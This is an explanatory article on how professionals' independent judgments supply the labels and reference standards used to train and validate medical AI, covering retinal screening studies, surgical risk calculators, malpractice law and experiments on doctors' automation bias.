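# Loss of independent human judgment as ground truth for training and validating AI

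## How human judgments train and test AI

AI systems that assist doctors, lawyers, translators and other professionals learn much of what they do from those professions' past work. A developer collects cases that people have already judged, trains a model to reproduce the judgments, and tests it on other cases judged by people. The loss of independent human judgment means that the supply of these judgments shrinks. When professionals adopt an AI's answer instead of forming their own, they leave records that look like human opinions but largely repeat the AI's. How much this would matter depends on what the opinions are used for, and medicine offers well-documented cases.

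### A retinal system from photograph to clinic

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment can prolong sight. Health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and ask a trained reader to grade each photograph. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google system that grades the photographs automatically.

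The team started with 128,175 photographs from EyePACS, a US screening network, and from three eye hospitals in India. To learn to grade photographs, a model needs training examples with labels, which are the answers attached to each case. In 2015, 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees were paid to label the images on a five-step scale from no retinopathy to the most advanced form. Each image received three to seven grades.

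Training then consisted of many small corrections. The neural network is a mathematical function with 22 million adjustable numbers that turns the pixels of a photograph into an estimate of severity. The training program compares the estimate with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times for every image. The developers gave the network no definition of a haemorrhage, or of a microaneurysm, the tiny bulge in a vessel wall that is often the earliest sign of disease. It had only the pixels and the labels to learn from, so training would push it to overlook any sign that the graders habitually overlooked.

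Gulshan and colleagues then validated the model, which means they measured its accuracy on cases it was not trained on. They used 9,963 American photographs from EyePACS and 1,748 from three French hospitals. Such a test needs a reference standard, the procedure that supplies the correct answers, and they used a vote by ophthalmologists. Eight graded the American images and seven the French ones, without seeing one another's grades. An image counted as "referable", meaning that the patient should see a specialist, if at least half of its graders thought so. At the setting intended for screening, the model flagged 97.5% of the referable American images (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.4% of the others (its specificity).

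Such figures do not necessarily hold for other systems and clinics. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an Indian comparison of several retinal systems, reported sensitivities from about 60% to 98%.

The Google system went on to screen more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked it there by drawing a random sample of images about once a quarter and having three ophthalmologists grade each one. Across 4,537 patients, the system recognised 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases, and it still referred the four patients whose disease it had graded too low. The analysis omits the hardest cases because it left out images on which the three ophthalmologists could not reach a consensus. At the sites that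 were diabetes clinics, patients had a photograph and an automatic grade but no full eye examination. If the system cleared a patient there, a person would probably grade the photograph only if it was drawn for the quarterly sample.

In the original study, the 54 graders supplied labels and the panels of seven and eight served as the reference standard. Human judgment can also provide a baseline, the measured performance of professionals working without AI. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) measured this baseline in Thailand's national screening programme. It compared the algorithm with the programme's graders, who were ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians, on about 25,000 images, and scored both against a panel of international retina specialists. The graders caught 73% of the images with moderate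 or worse disease and the algorithm caught 97%, though the graders raised slightly fewer false alarms.

Researchers still use baselines of this sort. For *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026), four radiologists with 3 to 17 years of experience read the test scans in shuffled order, without access to the reference diagnoses or the model's output.

Poor labels produce a poor model, which can then pass testing if the reference standard is also poor. Without a baseline for comparison, a hospital can know that a system catches 97% of cases but not whether using it would improve results.

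### Recorded outcomes and expert votes

Some medical models depend far less on anyone's opinion. *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that estimates a patient's risk of death and of seven kinds of complication within 30 days of an operation, using 21 facts known beforehand, such as age, diabetes and the type of procedure. The data covered 1,414,006 patients at 393 American hospitals. Trained and audited reviewers at each hospital determined every patient's outcome from the medical record or by contacting people after discharge.

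Of these patients, 18,909 (1.3%) died. For a randomly chosen pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the calculator gives the higher risk to the one who died about 94% of the time. Identifying who died did not require expert judgment, so the next round of data would still record deaths correctly even if all surgeons started copying the calculator's estimates.

The calculator still uses human judgment. One of its 21 inputs is the ASA class, a clinician's rating of the patient's general health, and a reviewer has to decide whether a wound meets the definition of infected. Bilimoria and colleagues also let surgeons raise the estimate when they see a danger that the inputs miss. For one common bowel operation, the first step of that adjustment raises the average predicted risk of death from 1.2% to 9.6%, and the second raises it to 17.9%.

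*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compares the calculator with the retinal system. The calculator's developers could check each prediction against an event, but the retinal system's developers had to ask experts, because a photograph does not come with a record of what was truly in the eye. Research on retinal AI has mostly kept to that approach. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, most of the evidence still comes from accuracy studies, and few trials follow what happens to patients.

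Evaluating AI-written text depends even more on human judgment. When a model drafts a consultation note, there is no single correct version to compare it with. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the best available check is for clinicians to compare the draft with the evidence and decide whether it is correct, complete and safe. One vendor's system alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week, far more than clinicians could review in this way.

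### Ground truth as a choice of procedure

Ground truth is whatever a developer treats as the correct answer when training or testing a model. In the retinal case it was the result of a procedure, and a different procedure would have given somewhat different answers, because ophthalmologists disagree. All eight graders of the American test set agreed on 85.6% of the healthier images but only 19.6% of the images that counted as referable.

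Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how the choice of grading procedure affects the results. Three retina specialists first graded a set of images separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, each specialist working alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the images with moderate or worse disease. A majority vote among the three caught 88%, missing 25 of the 210 diseased images, which the specialists identified only through discussion.

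The team then scored the same models both ways, using the measure that gave the surgical calculator its 94%, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Version of the retinal model | Scored against the majority vote | Scored against the discussed consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The middle model's two scores, 0.978 and 0.960, differ only in the rule used to settle disagreements among the three doctors. A developer who relied on the vote would have thought the sharper images improved the model more than the consensus showed.

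*Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model* describes a different rule, under which each retinal image passed from one ophthalmologist to the next until three had given the same grade. Sometimes no rule will produce a settled answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, largely disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist judged the warnings.

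Human labels contained errors even before AI could influence them. Models still learned well from these labels, and an experiment by Gulshan and colleagues suggests why. Collecting more grades per training image made almost no difference to the network's performance, but using fewer grades for the images used to measure and adjust the network hurt it considerably. Random errors in the training grades probably pull the network in different directions and mostly cancel out over a hundred thousand images, whereas errors in the grades used for evaluation directly distort the measurement.

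Combining graders' judgments does not remove the errors they share. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that their system may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss, because a majority vote labels those eyes healthy. Krause and colleagues found that dust specks and lens artefacts resembling disease caused similar problems across many images.

The most important requirement for human judgments used to test AI is that their errors be unrelated to the AI's. When a doctor and a model err separately, most of the model's mistakes show up as disagreements that someone can investigate. But if the doctor has simply adopted the model's answer, there is no disagreement to reveal a mistake.

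The Thai study gives an idea of how many errors can go unnoticed when graders and an algorithm agree. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues at first sent the specialist panel mainly the images on which the graders and the algorithm differed, and assumed that shared answers were right. They then sent the panel a random 5% of the agreed images, and it rejected about 4% of the shared answers on moderate or worse disease. Extending that correction to the whole set lowered the algorithm's sensitivity from 97% to 86% and the graders' from 73% to 61%. The graders and the algorithm shared these errors even though the study was meant to compare them and the graders had no reason to follow the algorithm.

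### How clinical records become training data

Paying 54 specialists to label photographs is expensive, so developers avoid it where they can. When Krause and colleagues enlarged the training set to more than 1.6 million images, they could not afford to have ophthalmologists regrade them all, so they reused the grades that EyePACS centres had given during screening. They reserved the full discussion procedure for 3,737 images, 0.22% of the total. In *A New Deep Learning Algorithm with Activation Mapping for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Pareja-Ríos, Ceruso and colleagues (2022) built their model on about half a million images that family doctors and ophthalmologists had classified during routine care.

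Radiology works in much the same way. After a scan, a radiologist writes a report for the doctor treating the patient, and the hospital files the two together. Years later, a research team gets permission to use the archive, removes the names and trains a model on the pairs. The model in *JECT* (2026) learned from 173,185 chest CT scans and their reports, with most of the scans coming from a single hospital's archive for 2003 to 2020. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) also used reports and, for one group of patients, the diagnosis codes that the hospital had entered during the same visit. The clinicians who wrote these records labelled the data unintentionally, while treating patients.

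Language models have largely removed the slow work of turning prose into labels. In *More performant and scalable* (2025), a language model marked 18 conditions as present or absent in each report. A CT model trained on these labels performed about as well as models trained on labels from costly annotation. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues applied a language model to nearly 2.2 million reports at a Munich hospital. It converted 96.5% of them into structured form with no human oversight, fast enough to process the whole archive in about ten weeks on one processor. Junior radiologists checked 920 of the converted reports and found unsupported statements in 1.0% of those for X-rays and 1.5% of those for CT scans.

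That is faithful copying, but the check compared the output only with the report, not with the patient's actual condition. The label will be "no nodule" whether the radiologist missed a nodule or accepted an AI's finding of no nodule without looking, and the wording of the report may not reveal which happened. An archive that stops in 2020 predates the language models that can now draft such reports, but the Munich archive runs to the end of 2025, so its dates can't rule out their use.

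Some developers openly use machine-made labels. In *Astra* (2026), the developers had their model write reports for 84,839 chest scans that had none, and added them to another model's training data. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why developers do this. Models get worse as cameras, patients and clinical routines change, and each retraining requires newly labelled cases. In one of the paper's examples, the old model labelled scans from an unfamiliar device and a new model learned from those labels, with good results on the scan shown. The developers in both projects knew which labels a machine had made, but a developer who collects ordinary clinical reports may not know which of them a machine wrote.

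Another way to save human effort is to train models that need fewer labels. The CT model in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) learned general features from scans without reports, and matched or beat four existing models. Developers still need some labelled cases to adapt it to a particular clinical task, and a reference standard to check whether it performs that task correctly.

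## The argument and its premises

Clinical records can train AI because they contain doctors' diagnoses. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) expect that once machines diagnose better than doctors, malpractice law will make using them compulsory in practice. Hospitals would then need fewer diagnosticians, fewer students would train for the work, and developers would run short of the human judgments they need to train and test new machines.

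Machines already outperform people at some tasks. The algorithm in the Thai study caught far more retinal disease than the human graders did, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) gives two more examples: reading mammograms and reading ultrasound scans for ovarian cancer.

### Two scenarios

Suppose that machines take over diagnosis while doctors still choose the treatment. The machine works well at first because people labelled its training data, but later it may need new data. Froomkin and colleagues give the example of a new scanner that takes sharper images. A radiologist who could recognise tumours on the old images would have little difficulty with the new ones, and might see things that were invisible before. But they argue that the sharper images are completely new to a model trained on the old ones, so its developers need a new set of labelled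 scans. The developers would normally ask expert radiologists for the labels, but after years of machine diagnosis few may be left. New labels can also be needed without new equipment, for instance when doctors want the model to find tumours earlier, when they are smaller.

Froomkin and colleagues think the old model could label the new images in the case of skin cancer. A clinic would photograph the same patch of skin with both cameras, and the old model's answer on the blurry photograph would become the label for the sharp one. They rule this out for radiology because a large group of patients would need two scans each and, with CT, two doses of radiation.

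This part of the argument is weaker than it was, because some newer models need fewer labels and, in the example from Ong and colleagues, an old model labelled scans from an unfamiliar device to train its successor. But a successor trained this way will tend to copy the old model's systematic mistakes, and somebody still has to check it before patients depend on it.

Developers could also wait to see which patients turn out to have cancer. Froomkin and colleagues object that this is a lot of work and may take years. Some errors are also discovered sooner than others. A surgeon who operates on a patient without a tumour finds out at once, whereas a missed tumour may grow slowly, and the patient may die of something else before it is found.

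The problem is worse if the machine also chooses the treatment, because the outcomes then depend on its own choices. If it always recommends a certain drug regimen for a type of cancer, nobody gathers new data on how those patients would do with radiation. Doctors who disagree or weigh side effects differently produce such comparative data without meaning to. Froomkin and colleagues concede that cancer care run by humans has a similar gap, since doctors cannot ethically leave patients with a deadly disease untreated for comparison.

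They then imagine a machine that always gives the same wrong diagnosis for a certain set of symptoms, and ask where it would get the data to suggest a different one. "If the answer is 'nowhere' then we have a problem," they write. "Nowhere" is probably too strong if doctors still choose treatments, because a patient who doesn't recover gives the doctor a reason to reconsider the diagnosis. It is more plausible when one system chooses both the diagnosis and the treatment, and every similar patient gets the same care.

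Froomkin and colleagues ask whether anyone could be confident that a model retrained on data it has influenced is still as good as it was when doctors and courts came to prefer it. They do not claim that such retraining must make the model worse. Even a model that did not get worse might stop improving, or reinforce an early choice when another would have been better. Experiments showing that models stay stable under retraining would therefore address only part of their concern.

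### An unpaid by-product of medical practice

A hospital pays a radiologist to diagnose its current patients. Over the years, that work also teaches the radiologist to label images well, a skill that future AI developers benefit from without having paid for it. Economists call this kind of side benefit a positive externality, and Froomkin and colleagues suggest that doctors' experience is one. When 54 doctors were paid to grade photographs for Google's retinal system, the fee covered the hours they spent grading but not the years of practice that made their grades valuable.

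Software saves a hospital money only if it replaces some other cost, and the obvious candidate is the specialist's salary. The median radiologist earned about $400,000 in 2015. A hospital deciding whether to replace its radiologists would weigh their salaries against the price of the software and the quality of care. It would have little reason to consider the labels they might have produced for a developer ten years later. Even if every hospital decides sensibly on these terms, the profession could become too small to supply the judgments that developers need.

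### The five premises

The article does not set out its argument as a list, but the reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Liability and cost lead professionals to adopt the AI's answer.
2. A judgment made after seeing that answer is not independent evidence.
3. Later models need independent judgments, and nothing else will do.
4. Without independent judgments, present errors persist unseen.
5. Without independent judgments, nobody can show that a professional who departed from the AI was right.

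If all five premises are true, a duty to follow AI erodes the evidence that justified the duty. Courts would impose the duty because studies had shown the AI to be more accurate than doctors working without it. AI systems, patients and equipment change, so someone would have to repeat those studies from time to time, and by then there might be no doctors who worked without AI.

The argument depends heavily on premise 3, because if biopsies or later outcomes can replace human judgment, doctors could follow the AI in every case and there would still be evidence for training and validating it. The last three premises are also worded more strongly than the article, which mostly describes risks. For example, Froomkin and colleagues say that a doctor who overrides a more accurate machine takes a "terrible malpractice risk", but they do not say that the doctor could never be proved right.

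### Does the law push doctors to follow AI?

The legal case for premise 1 begins with a 1928 Atlantic storm that sank coal barges the *T.J. Hooper* and another tugboat were towing. Neither tug had a working radio to receive storm warnings. Tugboats did not generally carry radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that going without one was negligent, because a radio was cheap and a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

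Hand later gave courts a formula for such cases. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose an AI reading costs $20 and, for one patient in 1,000, prevents a missed cancer that would do $100,000 of harm. The expected benefit is $100 per patient, so under the formula a hospital that skipped the reading would be negligent.

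For a long time, American courts made an exception for medicine. A doctor who followed customary practice was usually safe from liability, even if the custom was outdated. This is an obvious objection to premise 1. If most radiologists read scans unaided, a radiologist who does the same meets the standard, and anyone who relies on a new machine takes the legal risk.

Froomkin and colleagues accept that deference to medical custom can slow the adoption of AI, but they expect that effect to end. By 2000 a dozen states had expressly rejected such deference, and by 2009 almost half had adopted a standard of reasonable care. In the remaining states, AI would become the custom once most specialists used it, and doctors who did not use it would then be the ones at risk of liability.

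The law has since moved further in that direction. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often guide judges, finished a new summary of medical malpractice law. It defines reasonable care as what medical peers regard as competent, which Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, calls a fundamental shift from the institute's earlier position. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* explains that juries can now sometimes find a customary practice inadequate, though states may adopt the change at different times. This weakens the objection from custom but does not remove it, because the test still depends on what other doctors consider competent.

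Courts have sometimes quickly changed what they expect of doctors. In 1910 a Washington State court declined to treat failure to take an X-ray as clear negligence, after hearing that doctors used X-rays only as a matter of extreme care. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be negligent. Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to spread more easily than most medical technology, because a hospital can send its images to a computer elsewhere without installing a new machine.

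Legal pressure to use a technology can also continue after the evidence for it has weakened. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but patients kept winning malpractice cases, and about 85% of American births still involved monitoring when Froomkin and colleagues wrote.

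All these precedents concern a duty to use a device. A captain with a radio still decides whether to sail, and a doctor who orders an X-ray still has to interpret it. Premise 1 also requires that doctors adopt the machine's conclusion. Froomkin and colleagues themselves say that a doctor who believes the machine is wrong has a duty to step in, and that accepting a ludicrous diagnosis would be negligent.

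The pressure to agree with the AI would therefore be greatest in uncertain cases, where a doctor who overrides it and turns out to be wrong has to explain the decision. There are few legal precedents so far, but mock juries have sided with the patient more often when the AI had contradicted the radiologist (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

American doctors who prefer to diagnose unaided might also rely on the "two schools of thought" doctrine. When experts disagree about the best treatment, it protects a doctor whose choice has the support of a minority of the profession. Froomkin and colleagues argue that it would not generally protect people who simply refuse a demonstrably better technology. But few trials of retinal AI track patient outcomes, and with so little evidence, experts could reasonably disagree for years about whether a system is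 demonstrably better.

English law defers more to professional custom. Under the 1957 *Bolam* test, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. The 1997 *Bolitho* case added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court could in principle reject a profession's refusal to use a proven tool.

Berz argues that better average performance is not enough to create a duty to use AI or to follow it. The legal test is what a doctor could reasonably understand and act on at the time, and a good average can hide systematic harm to a minority group. In Berz's view, a duty arises only when an institution has endorsed the system and doctors know enough about it to make an informed decision for the patient in front of them. The law firm Kennedys likewise finds, in *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence*, that British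 clinicians currently have no duty to use AI.

Berz's conditions would delay a duty to follow AI, but a health service could meet them. The British government wants the NHS to be the most AI-enabled care system in the world. English judges already rely on official clinical guidelines and expect a doctor who departs from an established protocol to explain why. Under a national guideline to act on an AI's reading, doctors who disagreed with the reading would have to justify themselves.

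The legal incentives are mixed for now. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke advises doctors to use AI to confirm their judgment rather than replace it, but she thinks jurors may come to see following the AI as the reasonable choice. Her advice would preserve independent judgment if doctors reached a view before seeing the AI's answer and recorded that view separately.

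*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a heart-screening tool in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, now wants laws that protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. That seems fair to doctors, but a law that protected only those who followed the AI, and not those who overrode it, would give doctors another reason to follow it.

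Cost could have the same effect. Froomkin and colleagues point out that insurers may insist on AI if it is cheaper, whatever malpractice law requires.

### How widely doctors use AI

Doctors have taken up AI quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 physicians and ended in early February. Over 80% of respondents said they used AI at work, double the share in 2023. By November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) had reported a new survey in which use had surged during the year and many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions.

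Hospitals have adopted AI too. In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US used predictive AI connected to their health records, according to figures cited in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). Fewer, 31.5%, used generative AI, which can write text such as clinical notes, and a further 24.7% planned to introduce it soon.

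None of these figures measures the deference rate, the share of cases in which a professional adopts the AI's answer without judging the case. Most of the use in the AMA survey was for documentation and summaries, and a doctor who has AI write up a consultation may have made the diagnosis alone. But nearly 40% of the physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points since 2024. This use is closer to the decision, because a summary of the recommended treatment can easily determine what the doctor prescribes.

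Doctors are probably most likely to defer to AI where they know least. Newsroom America's *Study: 556,200 Doctors Now Using AI* (2026), a summary of a Harvard report, says that many of those doctors ask about matters outside their expertise, where they are less able to spot a wrong answer. Loss of skill, which worried 88% of the AMA's respondents at least mildly, would separately worsen the shortage of independent judgments.

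*Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the AMA and five specialty societies objected to descriptions of AI as smarter than physicians, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions. Their objection has some legal weight, because courts ask what doctors regard as competent, and a profession that publicly defends its own judgment is unlikely to call unaided diagnosis incompetent soon. The objection is weaker evidence of what a busy doctor does when an AI's answer is already on the screen.

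Taken literally, premise 1 is unproven. None of the figures cited here measure how often doctors adopt an AI's answer without judging the case themselves, and the law does not yet clearly require them to do so. The pressure on doctors to use AI is much better documented, and that pressure could be enough for the argument. If premise 2 is right and just seeing the AI's answer compromises a doctor's judgment, independent evidence would dwindle even if doctors who routinely consult AI still made up their own minds.

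## What makes a judgment independent of AI

Premise 2 is that a judgment made after seeing the AI's answer is not independent evidence. Nobody can test whether a doctor has made up their own mind, which is what independence means in everyday speech. A usable definition has to refer to something researchers can count, and errors are the obvious candidate.

### Unrelated errors

A person's judgment is independent of an AI if, given the true answer, knowing that the AI erred gives no information about whether the person erred. Suppose that 1,000 patients have cancer, and that the AI misses 100 of the cancers and a radiologist misses 200. If their errors are unrelated, the radiologist will miss about 20 of the AI's 100, the same 20% as overall. A radiologist who misses 60 of those 100 is not independent. In symbols, for patients with cancer:

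P(radiologist errs | AI errs) = P(radiologist errs)

The same must hold for patients without cancer. The phrase "given the true answer" is needed because any two competent readers will agree most of the time. Both recognise most tumours, so their agreement doesn't mean that either copied the other.

A judgment can be independent of AI without being accurate. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI chose the optimal treatment in only 47.1% of 225 decisions about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A coin toss is also independent of AI, but it is useless as a label. A judgment can also be accurate without being independent. A doctor who copies an AI that is right 97% of the time will be right just as often, but the doctor's answers can't reveal the AI's errors because they always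 match the AI's answers.

A judgment can be sincere without being independent. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, and the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane describes it as "invisible from the inside" in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* A radiologist can look less carefully because the AI found nothing, then honestly report having reached a conclusion alone. Legal responsibility doesn't show that a judgment was independent either, because a doctor who is liable for an error may have copied it from the AI.

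Even people who never see the AI's answer can make the same mistakes as the AI, because some cases are hard for everyone. The Thai graders and the retinal algorithm shared errors in this way. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw the AI's wrong diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, and physicians who did not see it did so in 40.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counting how often doctors repeat an AI's mistakes therefore exaggerates its influence on them, unless the count is compared with how often doctors make the same mistakes without seeing the AI's answer.

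### Experiments with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

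| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists had judged the images independently of the AI, the two columns would be about equal. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying these figures to clinical practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a hospital would likely accept.

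*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how a commercial AI product's real mistakes affected people reading mammograms. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these images when using the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

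The set also contained 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, and the readers did better on these with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% alone. The low unaided figure shows that these images misled people as well as the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm unaided, but only two did with the AI. The AI had flagged three areas, but its suspicion scores were only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

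Chatbots can have a similar effect on diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

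Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors in the flawed group. If that group did no worse on the other three, its loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large. Use of the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. ChatGPT-4o is an old model now, but the trial mainly tested the physicians because the researchers planted the errors.

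A physician who changes a wrong answer to the AI's right one has also been influenced, though to the patient's benefit. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures helpful and harmful influence separately. Its 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong at first and the model was right. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up in about a third of cases.

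Supporting citations made the model more persuasive whether its advice was right or wrong. With a citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker version of this pattern among 257 medical students choosing medicines for written cases. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The explanations were equally fluent in both cases, so the students could not use fluency to tell good advice from bad.

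Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the AI's answer, may work better. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study, led by Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. When the AI's rating appeared first, the radiologists followed the altered ratings in 36.1% of cases. This fell to 17.8% with heatmaps. However, all the radiologists read the images unaided, then with the AI, then with heatmaps, so practice could explain some of the improvement, even though the sessions were at least a month apart.

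### Doctors who resisted the AI

Other experiments found much less influence. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed photographs of skin conditions to 153 primary care physicians, who typed in their diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whereas members of the public doing an easier task became much less accurate. Medical students who did the physicians' task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which suggests that experience protects doctors from its influence.

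This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. That switch may matter little to the patient, but comparing the physician's answer with the AI's will no longer reveal the error.

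The low accuracy also complicates a second measure in the study. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was right. Each physician saw about 2.5 cases on which the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each of these cases correctly would get them all wrong about three times in four.

A small study of brain scans is more convincing because its readers started with higher accuracy, which left more room for a decline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it 19 times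 out of 30 in both conditions.

Radiologists can also discount an AI in routine work. In a Swedish screening trial of about 55,000 women, an AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. The trade outlet DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by just the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by just one radiologist.

The aneurysm readers and the Swedish clinicians were both resisting the AI's alarms. A reader can inspect a spot the AI has marked and decide that it is harmless, but a tumour the AI overlooks has no mark to draw attention to it. This may be why the NHS readers, when using the AI, rejected more false alarms but missed more cancers. If so, doctors' judgments are least independent when the AI misses something.

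*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) offers the best evidence that doctors can be too sceptical. Huang and colleagues gave 372 Danish primary care physicians, from 21.5% of the country's clinics, written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and estimated it again. The result came from a dipstick, the familiar urine test, for some physicians and from a hypothetical AI tool for others. The researchers told them that either method would detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of uninfected patients.

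With those figures, a 50% initial probability of infection should rise to about 67% after a positive result and fall to 25% after a negative one. The physicians changed their estimates 41% less for the AI than for the dipstick, and about a third effectively ignored the AI. Those who ignored it kept their independence but lost useful information. The AI influenced the other two-thirds, who responded to a positive result about as much as the evidence justified but too little to a negative one. Physicians at clinics that used more technology were more likely to use the AI, so some of the resistance may fade as such tools become familiar.

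Huang and colleagues also told some of the physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, so seeing the dipstick as well added nothing. These physicians still treated two positive results as separate pieces of evidence. For the patient above, counting the same evidence twice would wrongly raise the estimated probability from 67% to 80%. A hospital makes a similar mistake if it counts a doctor's agreement with a visible AI answer as an independent second opinion.

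### Five working arrangements

How a hospital combines doctors and AI affects how much independent judgment is left. The arrangements below are ordered from the most independent judgment to the least.

| Working arrangement | What remains independent |
|---|---|
| Blind reading | The whole judgment, except for errors that the doctor and the AI share for other reasons |
| Blind first reading, then revision | The first answer, if the doctor records it before seeing the AI's |
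| Reading with the AI's answer visible | Part of the judgment, depending on the reader and the case |
| Editing an AI draft | Mainly the corrections |
| Signing off | Little beyond the rejection of obvious mistakes |

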